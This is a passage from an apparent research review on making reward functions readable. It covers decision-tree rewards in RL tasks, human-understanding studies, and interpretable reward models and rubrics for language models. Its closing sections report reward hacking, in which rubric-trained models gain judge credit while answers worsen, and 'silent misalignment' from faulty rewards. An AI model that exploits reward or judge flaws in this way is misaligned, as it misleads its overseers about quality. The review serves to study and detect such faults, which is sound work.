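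The car is rewarded for facing away from the goal because of the obstacles. In many successful recordings, the car first turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle. In many failed ones, it drove straight at the goal and got stuck against an obstacle for a long time. Suppose a successful recording scores 200 over 200 steps and a failed one scores 0. While far from the goal, the successful car spends 60 steps facing away from it and 20 facing it. The stuck car spends 10 steps facing away and 190 facing the goal. The algorithm gives each step an equal share of its recording's score, which is 1 per step in the successful recording and 0 in the failed one. The average is therefore 60/70 = 0.86 for steps facing away and 20/210 = 0.10 for steps facing the goal.

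The algorithm had a feature that records contact with an obstacle, and a test on that feature would have separated these recordings for the right reason. Bewley and Lecue don't know why the algorithm didn't use it, but suspect the respondents did not penalise collisions consistently. They also can't explain a test at a bearing of about −39°, which they attribute to chance.

The tree also made the agent's training easier to follow. Counts of the steps that one agent spent in each leaf during each of its 1,000 episodes showed that it had learned to avoid the penalties outside the corridor by episode 50. After that it explored little and mostly collected the moderate reward for facing away. Visits to the goal peaked around episode 700 and then declined. Episodes 950 and 975 would both have looked like successes from their total learned reward, which was in the top 10%, but the car reached the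 goal in only one of them. In the other, it drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

In a run where an oracle labelled the agent's own recordings, the RoboCar tree rewarded both being near the goal and facing it. This fits Bewley and Lecue's explanation, because an agent that follows a false rule produces recordings that provide evidence against that rule. But the labels also came from a different source, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recordings.

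A reader can also confirm that a reward is right. In one FoodLava run, the leaf with the highest reward began at 7.95 horizontally and 8.06 vertically, close to where the food region begins, at 8 in both directions. Comparing trees can also show how the labellers judge behaviour. None of the trees learned from people contained a test on the agent's actions, so every reward depended only on the state. Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalising from this, but it suggests that people judge an agent more by where it is than by what it does at each moment.

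### From a rule back to the labels behind it

Bewley and colleagues examined the best of their ten trees for Chase, a flight task. This tree has 17 leaves and tests all four features that the oracle's reward depends on. It has a test at the altitude limit of 50 and gives a low reward below it. But it has no test at the ideal distance to the other aircraft, which is 20. The lowest distance it tests is 43.3, so an agent at a distance of 5 earns as much as one at 20 if the other features are the same. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the labels included too few comparisons that depended on this difference.

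They could also check how much evidence supported each rule. The leaf for flying too low contained 30 steps from only four recordings, but the evidence for its penalty was unanimous. In 49 labels, the oracle compared one of these recordings with one that visited the neighbouring leaf above the limit, and it always preferred the one that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf.

Another leaf gave a high reward for being more than 73 away from the other aircraft, which makes little sense. Bewley and colleagues found that it contained only one step, taken from the eighth-best recording in the set, so its reward was high because that flight had scored well. An engineer who finds such a leaf can merge it with its neighbour or collect more labels. A third leaf contained mostly good states and a few very bad ones. Bewley and colleagues suggest that a test for the altitude limit would probably have separated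 them.

A person can also use the tree to explain the rewards in a single flight. In one 20-step example, the reward rose over the first 16 steps as the agent closed in, then fell sharply when the agent dropped below an altitude of 50. Bewley and colleagues turned this into a short text that a pilot could read, listing which rules applied at each step. They know of no method that could produce such a compact explanation from a neural network.

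Some of the tree's tests use features that are not in the oracle's reward. For example, the tree penalises the agent for moving away from the other aircraft, whereas the oracle's reward uses only the current distance. This could be causal confusion, but it could also help the agent by giving it a signal before the distance grows. Agents trained on this tree did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, so a reader who treated every unexpected feature as a fault might have removed something useful.

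### Faults that good performance hides

In CartPole, an agent moves a cart along a track to keep a pole balanced on it. Kalra and Brown used a true reward of 1 for each step on which the pole is within 12° of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. An oracle compared recordings of an agent that moved at random. In these recordings, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the end of the allowed range, so the oracle's comparisons contained little information about the cart's position.

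They trained a tree with three tests and four leaves, and plotted each test as a map over position and angle. The tree rewarded small pole angles, but none of its tests captured the limit on the cart's position. To find out whether this mattered, they trained agents from the usual starting position near the centre and from positions between 2.35 and 2.45, at the edge of the allowed range. The table gives the average true return over ten training runs, out of a maximum of 200.

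| Reward used in training | Usual start | Start near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

From the usual starting position, the agent trained on the tree's hard output got a perfect score. When it started near the edge, it still learned to balance the pole, but outside the allowed range. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, where a wrong reward produces good behaviour under the training conditions, so performance doesn't reveal the fault. Balancing the pole is usually enough to keep the cart in range, so an agent rewarded only for balancing behaves correctly until the conditions change.

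The network had the same fault. Kalra and Brown argue that the tree let them detect it before training an agent, whereas with the network they had to train one first. That advantage is limited in this task, because if the network received only position and angle, anyone could have plotted its output over those two inputs and seen that position made no difference. The argument is stronger for rewards with dozens of inputs, which can't all be shown on one plot.

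The tree's small size, as well as the biased recordings, may explain why it left out position. Each path through the tree contains two tests, and each test divides the map of position and angle along a straight line. Two lines can't enclose the rectangle in which the true reward is 1, so with hard output a tree of this size could not have represented the true reward even with perfect data. The network had no such limit and still failed, which suggests that the biased recordings were enough to cause the fault.

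Causal confusion also appeared in Breakout, where the player scores by hitting bricks with a ball. Kalra and Brown found no sign that their tree recognised these hits. Instead, it gave different rewards to screens with many missing bricks and screens with few. Missing bricks accompany a high score but don't earn the points. The confusion doesn't show in the agent's behaviour, because an agent has to hit bricks to make them disappear.

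The two rewards could encourage different behavior in a very skilled player. The true reward counts each brick once, when it is broken, but the tree keeps giving reward for as long as the bricks are missing. Because the game puts up a new wall when the old one is cleared, a player able to clear it could get more of the tree's reward by leaving the last few bricks in place. Typical scores in the experiment were far too low to reveal this difference.

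In Beam Rider, the player shoots at enemy ships. One tree gave a reward of 1 to screens on which the agent seemed about to hit a ship, but 0 to screens on which it had just hit one. A hit produces a yellow flash, and Kalra and Brown found that losing a life does too, so the tree had apparently learned to give yellow flashes a low reward. The fault showed in the agents' behavior, because the agents that hid at one side of the screen without firing were avoiding both kinds of flash. However, agents trained on the network's reward hid there too, so the cause may lie more in the shared training data than in the tree.

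### What the audits leave open

In all these cases, the researchers knew the true reward, and Bewley and Lecue had built RoboCar and FoodLava themselves. Kalra and Brown expected CartPole's labels to be biased before they looked at the tree. Nobody gave a mix of faulty and correct trees to readers who did not know the true reward and counted how many faults they found. The cases therefore show that faults can be visible in a tree, but not how often a person would notice them.

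Some faults should be easier to notice than others. The RoboCar tree contains a rule that rewards facing away from the goal, which a reader only has to recognise as odd. The CartPole tree has no rule about position, so a reader has to think of the end of the track unprompted. In Chase, a reader who doesn't know the ideal distance would probably approve of a tree that rewards getting closer. Even an odd rule can seem reasonable if a reader thinks of a reason for it. A reader of the RoboCar tree might decide that facing away is good because the car often has to go around obstacles.

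A fault can also be hard to repair once it is found. Changing the value of a leaf is easy, but setting the RoboCar reward for facing away to 0 would not remove the penalty for leaving the corridor. Bewley and Lecue recommend balancing the recordings better or collecting labels while the agent learns. Kalra and Brown leave the repair of faulty trees to future work, which could, for example, adjust individual tests and leaves in response to human feedback.

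Size limits these audits too, since Kalra and Brown already struggled to read a tree of 16 leaves when its tests were on images.

### How well other people understand a reward

To compare ways of explaining a reward, researchers first need to measure understanding. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four tests for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

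- People describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions.
- They pick the relevant features from a list and give them weights.
- They choose the best of several recorded behaviours.
- They demonstrate the behaviour that they think earns the most reward.

The first two tests measure knowledge of the reward itself, and the others measure whether people can work out the behaviour it leads to. Sanneman and Shah point out that someone may understand every feature and weight but still be unable to turn them into a plan.

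Sanneman and Shah's 2021 paper describes a planned experiment but reports no results. The experiment was designed to compare two groups of explanations. The first group shows the reward's features and weights, either in full, as a selection or combined into broader concepts called abstractions. The second shows behaviour, such as the best and worst possible routes. Sanneman and Shah expected features and weights to work better for simple rewards and tasks, and behaviour to work better for complex ones.

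*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of explanations in experiments with people. Rewards with more features led to a higher workload and poorer understanding. Showing the reward directly was effective for both simple and complex rewards, so showing behaviour did not have the expected advantage for complex ones. Explanations that gave full or nearly full information came with a higher workload. Abstractions helped people understand the reward better than everything except direct information, and they also reduced the workload for complex rewards.

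These findings support short feature lists, but they also suggest that a longer list can be worth reading if people have the time. Someone auditing a reward before training probably has enough time, unlike a pilot who receives an explanation in flight.

### Does the size of a reward predict understanding?

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) come closest to testing leaf count in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. They divided the cells of a 5-by-5 grid into one to eight groups and showed people the groups as a heat map. A reward tree also divides states into groups with one value each, but it describes the groups with rules.

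They measured two properties of each grouping. Complexity is the number of bits of information that a cell's group gives about which cell it is. Distortion is the average squared error in predicting a cell's reward from its group. Suppose four equally likely cells have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.6 and −1. Putting the two good cells in one group and the two bad ones in another gives group averages of 0.9 and −0.8 and a distortion of 0.025. Pairing 1 with −0.6 and 0.8 with −1 gives averages of 0.2 and −0.1 and a distortion of 0.725. Both groupings have a complexity of one bit, but people can predict the rewards much more accurately from the first.

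The researchers included groupings of this unhelpful kind so that they could vary distortion and complexity separately. Participants then took two tests. In the ranking test, they put features in order of importance. The score is the number of pairwise comparisons that their ranking shares with the correct one, divided by the number of distinct comparisons across both. If the correct order is A, B, C and a person answers A, C, B, the rankings share A over B and A over C but disagree about B and C. That makes two shared comparisons out of four distinct ones, for a score of 0.5. In the route test, participants drew the best path they could find through the grid. If the best path earns 6, the worst earns −4 and theirs earns 4, they lose 2 of a possible 10 points and score 0.8. They also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard six-question survey of workload.

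The analysis covers 45 of the 51 people who completed the grid experiment. Each person saw one grid whose rewards fell steadily with distance from the best cell and one with random rewards. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that two quantities always rise together and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises.

| Relationship | Random grid | Smooth grid |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and ranking score | −0.83 | −0.97 |
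| Distortion and route score | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |

When Sanneman and colleagues combined the two grids and allowed for differences between participants, all three relationships were significant. A second experiment, with 47 participants, used rewards based on colours. Ranking scores again fell with distortion, and workload rose with complexity, but route scores were not significantly related to distortion. The researchers think the displays may have been too complicated. If so, how a reward is displayed can matter as well as what it contains.

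The link between distortion and understanding is partly built in, because people can't learn a reward from a map that doesn't show it. It also matters less for a reward tree with hard output, because the tree is the agent's actual reward and its leaf values contain no distortion unless someone shortens the tree for the reader. The link between complexity and workload applies more directly. More leaves probably mean more work, but the correlation was moderate in one grid and weak in the other, which suggests that leaf count is only a rough guide.

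None of these studies varied sparsity, so they can't show whether a reward that is zero almost everywhere is easier to understand than one with two values everywhere. None of them asked people to read a decision tree, either. The number of features is the best-supported predictor of understanding. The evidence for leaf count and sparsity is indirect or missing.

### Understanding a reward and judging it

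Knowing what a reward contains may not be enough to tell whether it is good. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), people chose between reward functions, and a good choice was one that would improve the resulting policy. When they saw only the rewards, 55% of them did no better than random guessing. Reported workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 when they also saw an alignment score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and to 1.83 when they saw a visual display as well. Most participants (91%) said the extra information improved their understanding and reduced mental demand.

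All the reported percentages match fractions of 11, so the sample was probably tiny. Still, this is the most direct evidence on whether people can judge a reward by reading it, and it isn't encouraging. The results also suggest that it would help to show people how a reward ranks recorded behaviour, next to the reward itself. Bewley and colleagues' method of tracing a leaf to the labels behind it gives an engineer similar information.

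*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) also found that people benefit from seeing more than one kind of explanation. The study tested how well 124 non-experts understood an agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent. Another saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from an action, and a third saw both. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. The bars show an agent's predictions rather than its reward function, so the study provides little evidence about reading trees. But it shows that splitting a reward into named parts doesn't guarantee that people will understand it.

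### Probing a reward that nobody can read

Engineers can also look for faults in a neural network's reward after training. Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps and altered input images, and found that one network's reward depended only on whether a goal block was visible.

But they concluded that these methods poorly predict whether a reward will still work in a new environment. A change in the environment can alter the network's output without harming the agent. Suppose a new background colour adds 5 to the reward in every state. A probe would show a large change, but if every episode has the same length, each policy gains the same amount and the best policy stays the same. The methods therefore detect many harmless differences along with major faults, and a person still has to tell them apart.

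*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* extends the approach from single inputs to whole recordings of behaviour. Comparing two recordings of the same length would remove the false alarm in the example, because the new background adds the same amount to both. The method also works with any kind of reward function, whereas Sanneman and Shah's tests were designed for weighted sums.

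Probing reveals only what someone thinks to test. If a network had learned the RoboCar fault, an engineer would have to compare the rewards for two cars that are both far from the goal and inside the corridor, one facing the goal and one facing away. Few people would expect the car facing away to get the higher reward. The tree's clearest advantage over a network is that it lists this combination without anyone having to guess it.

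A tree has little advantage over a network when the fault is a missing rule. In CartPole, for example, the reward may lack a rule for the end of the track. An engineer who thinks of this can move the cart past 2.4 with the pole upright and see whether the reward stays the same. This single test works equally well on a network and a tree. Otherwise, the engineer is likely to miss the fault in both.

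## Can the reward models of language models be built on a few readable features?

A reward tree for an aircraft can test altitude because the simulator provides it as a variable. Text has no ready-made variables like this. A program can count the words in an answer, but no simple formula measures whether the answer is correct, clear or safe. A neural network has to detect these qualities, so the feature map is a network that people can't read.

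The standard reward model for a language model already computes its score as a weighted sum. It turns the prompt and answer into a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers inside the network, and its last layer gives each number a weight. But the numbers have no labeled meanings, so a person can't tell from the weights what the model rewards. Researchers have tried to replace these numbers with named ratings, features found inside the network, or written criteria that another language model checks.

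### Named ratings and concepts

Multi-attribute reward models predict how people would rate an answer on several qualities, then combine the predictions into one score. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset, people rated answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, combines ratings of this kind using weights that a second network computes.

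Li built a reward model whose last step is a small decision tree. He trained the final layer of a 27-billion-parameter reward model to predict the five HelpSteer2 ratings, then fitted a tree with three levels of tests to the differences between two answers' ratings. The result scored 95.4 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. The model he started from scored 94.3. The additional human ratings may explain this gain just as well as the tree does.

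The tree's first tests check whether the predicted helpfulness of the two answers differs by more than about 0.03 points. A reader can see that helpfulness decides the preference, but not why one answer scored higher. "Helpfulness" is also an overall judgement, so it explains little about a preference. The tree compares two answers instead of scoring one, so a designer would need to adapt it before using it to train a language model.

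Laguna and colleagues use a longer list of ten concepts, which adds instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability to Li's five. Their concept bottleneck reward model computes

r(x,y) = w₁(x)c₁(x,y) + … + w₁₀(x)c₁₀(x,y),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and each c is a concept score. The weights depend on the prompt. Suppose an answer scores 2 for correctness and 1 for readability. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which might suit a maths question, it earns 1.8. With the weights reversed, it earns 1.2. One list of weights therefore can't describe the whole reward, and the network that chooses the weights is as hard to read as the one that scores the concepts.

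Labelling every concept for every pair of answers is expensive, so the algorithm selects which labels to collect. It favours labels with a high expected information gain, which is large when plausible versions of the model make confident but conflicting predictions. Suppose two equally plausible versions give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that answer A is more coherent than answer B. Their average is 0.5, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit, while each version alone has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. The expected gain is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both versions give 0.5, the gain is 0, because the label can't show which version is better.

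Laguna and colleagues compared rules for choosing labels on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. Over five runs, concept accuracy rose fastest when they chose labels by information gain. A rule that also used each concept's influence on the reward came second, and choosing the most uncertain predictions was not clearly different from choosing at random. Preference accuracy was similar for all the rules. They plot both accuracies as curves but don't give the numbers.

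The model predicted preferences about equally well whether its concept scores were more or less accurate, so predicting preferences well doesn't show that the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

The baselines were all other ways of choosing labels, with no black-box model for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy is lost by using the bottleneck. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the researchers calculated the preference labels as a weighted sum of them. The concepts were therefore certain to be sufficient for predicting the preference labels, which may not be true for people's own preferences.

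### Features found inside the network

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid concept labels altogether. Their model, SARM, looks for readable features in the hidden state with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of numbers as a much longer list that is almost entirely zeros:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

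Here x is the hidden state and b is a learned offset. The encoder W_enc turns x into a list 16 times as long, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to 0. The decoder W_dec then uses these entries to produce x̂, a reconstruction of the hidden state. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. Since the autoencoder can use only a few entries at a time, each entry tends to specialise in one recurring pattern. In the smaller versions of SARM, at most 144 of the 49,152 features can be active for any one answer.

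Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 50 million passages of web text, using the hidden state at the end of each sentence. They then attached the encoder halfway up a language model, removed the layers above it and added one weight per feature. The reward is the weighted sum of the active features' strengths. They trained the weights and the remaining layers on 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, leaving the encoder fixed.

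GPT-4o named the features by reading passages that activated them. It described one feature, which has a weight of 0.00080, as calculations and programming, and another, which has a weight of −0.00088, as harmful actions and advice. Together, these two features would add 0.0080 − 0.0044 = 0.0036 to the score of an answer that activates the first at a strength of 10 and the second at 5.

Some feature names fit their passages poorly. One of the three passages shown for "ethical considerations" just invites the user to ask more questions. A feature named for numerical calculation also has a positive weight. Two of its passages appear to answer the same heat problem, one with 2,496 joules and the other with 2,508, so at most one can be right. The feature seems to detect calculations, whether or not they are correct.

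On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the largest version of SARM did better than every model it was compared with. The table shows some of the 2025 results.

| Reward model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, largest version | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | Not public | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Llama | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| SARM with an untrained encoder at the start | 4.3 billion | 68.4 |
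| ArmoRM | 7.5 billion | 66.5 |
| SARM, smaller version | 2.7 billion | 64.2 |

Unlike the flight and Atari trees, SARM shows no loss of accuracy from its readable form, but that form is much less restrictive. Explaining the reward for one answer means reading up to 144 terms in the smaller versions, and the complete reward function has tens of thousands of weights.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety. Rewards for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while rewards for all other answers barely changed. Changing a weight in the formula can affect only answers in which the feature is active, so the experiment tests whether this feature is active mainly in safe answers. The result supports that, though for only one feature. However, the other answers included both unsafe answers to safety prompts and answers to every other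 kind of prompt, so a rise in rewards for the unsafe ones could be hard to see.

### Readable weights on unreadable detectors

In all these designs, people can read only the last step. If a model gives "correctness" a weight of 0.8, a reader knows that a high correctness score raises the reward, but not what raises the correctness score. It might rise with a confident tone or neat formatting. The feature's name would then hide the kind of causal confusion that Bewley and Lecue could see in their RoboCar tree.

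Laguna and colleagues respond to part of this objection by measuring concept accuracy separately, which they say earlier work on multi-attribute rewards failed to do. They also built their detectors on a language model released before UltraFeedback, so that it could not have seen the dataset. But they measured accuracy against GPT-4o's labels, so a detector that copied GPT-4o's mistakes would look accurate. When Li fitted trees to the preferences of people and of different language models, the trees for people and GPT-4o tested helpfulness first, but the tree for Llama-3.1-8B tested verbosity first. Labels from a judge like Llama-3.1-8B would teach a detector to favour long answers.

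Laguna and colleagues also acknowledge that a concept bottleneck can leak. Training on preferences may cause a concept score to carry information that helps predict the preference but is unrelated to the concept. For instance, a "coherence" score could rise slightly for longer answers.

Zhang and colleagues concede that a sparse autoencoder's features aren't guaranteed to match concepts people care about, and that some may need further analysis or repair. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a search through such features left some differences in reward unexplained. *SparseRM* (2025) feeds selected features into another small neural network, so even its last step isn't a readable sum.

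The best answer to the objection is to test a detector by changing only the quality it is supposed to detect. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for formatting in *SteerRM*. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting (such as headings and bold type) and one without, and looked for sparse features that were consistently more active in the formatted version. Switching off ten of these features in existing reward models raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the part of the RM-Bench benchmark where style is most misleading.

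This works well for formatting because a program can remove Markdown without changing the content. Changing only the correctness or honesty of an answer is much harder. Sun and colleagues also found that autoencoders trained on an ordinary language model reconstructed the hidden states of reward models well only up to layer 9. They suggest that reward training changes the later layers. SARM takes its features from the middle of the network and keeps training the layers below after freezing the encoder. Zhang and colleagues named the features once this training was finished, so the names describe the final model, but the features may no longer separate patterns as cleanly as they did on web text.

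### Training on written criteria

Li, Laguna and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs of existing answers, but none trained a language model on the rewards. There is therefore no direct evidence of how fast or how well a language model would learn from these three rewards. Results on a fixed set of answers may not carry over to training, because the language model keeps producing new answers and training reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) did train on preferences scored with ArmoRM's method, but its aim was to study how preference training changes a model's internal features.

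Rubrics, which are lists of written criteria, have more evidence from training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt its own rubric, usually written by a language model from a reference answer. Another language model, the judge, decided whether an answer met each criterion. The reward was the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria.

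One prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The rubric has two essential criteria (weighted 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one about a pitfall (0.9), for a total of 5.3. Suppose an answer calculates 780 correctly and explains every step, but recommends giving it all at once. It fails the criteria on the safe dose (1.0), the reason for a partial correction (0.7) and the risk of overcorrection (0.9). It still scores 2.7/5.3 = 0.51, because a weighted sum gives credit for the correct arithmetic even when the advice is dangerous.

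Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. They sampled 16 answers per prompt. If a yes/no reward gives all 16 answers 0, the model learns nothing from that prompt, whereas a rubric can still rank them by partial success. Rubrics could therefore speed up learning, but the reported gains are in final scores, which don't show how quickly the model learned.

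The table shows results on 1,000 held-out medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers with criteria written by doctors.

| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

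Rubrics improved the score by 8.1 points without reference answers and by 4.2 points with them. But in all three rubric rows, the judge read the rubric and gave a single overall rating. This worked better than the explicit weighted sum, but it left out the only step that people could have checked by arithmetic. Gunjal and colleagues describe the weighted sum as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

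When Gunjal and colleagues used the same short list of generic criteria for every prompt, such as "the response is concise", the model performed worse than with a separate rubric for each prompt. Each medical prompt has only about 7.5 criteria, so someone can easily read the reward for one answer. But the whole training set has 154,808 criteria, so nobody is likely to read the whole reward function before training.

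The results also depend on how the researchers measured quality. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both provided the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so the model may have learned to score well with that particular grader. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that offers a more independent check, training with rubrics raised accuracy by up to 7% (relative) over training with simple ratings. None of the comparisons included a reward model trained on human preferences. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining rubrics with automatic checks of whether answers are correct worked better than either alone.

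### Meeting the criteria without improving the answer

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether rising rubric scores reflect better answers. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three models more capable than these judges then checked their decisions. The researchers measured how often all three disagreed with the training judge when it newly credited an answer with meeting a criterion.

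| Training judge and subject | Share of new credit rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak judge, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge, medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong judge, science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

These training results bear out the opaque-detector objection. The criteria were readable, but the weak judge increasingly gave credit for things the answers didn't contain. In 36% of the 53,447 cases of mistaken credit, it accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In another 35%, it treated something unstated as if the answer had said it, and in the rest it accepted a point that was only related to the criterion. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

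The second problem lies in the rubrics, and a better judge didn't solve it. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

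Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the mix of criteria in the rubrics is the cause. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of error and unwanted-content criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer answers with more claims can meet more criteria even if some claims are false. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that optimising a partial list of what people value can sacrifice the rest.

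The link between the types of criteria and the decline in quality is only a correlation, the researchers trained one model per setting, and a panel of other language models judged overall quality. The panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but no people compared the answers' overall quality. Still, the finding casts doubt on Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench gains, because HealthBench also gives most of its weight to things an answer should contain. The trained model in this study also scored higher on HealthBench, while judges without a rubric rated its answers as worse.

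Some remedies make the criteria harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each training step, using the same subset for every answer to a prompt. On new questions, this raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. People can still read the full rubric, even though each training step uses only part of it. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training.

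Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing a more direct remedy, adding criteria that penalise errors. Gunjal and colleagues had already tried removing such "pitfall" criteria from their rubrics, and the score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that language models write these criteria poorly, because writing them well requires anticipating how an answer will go wrong.
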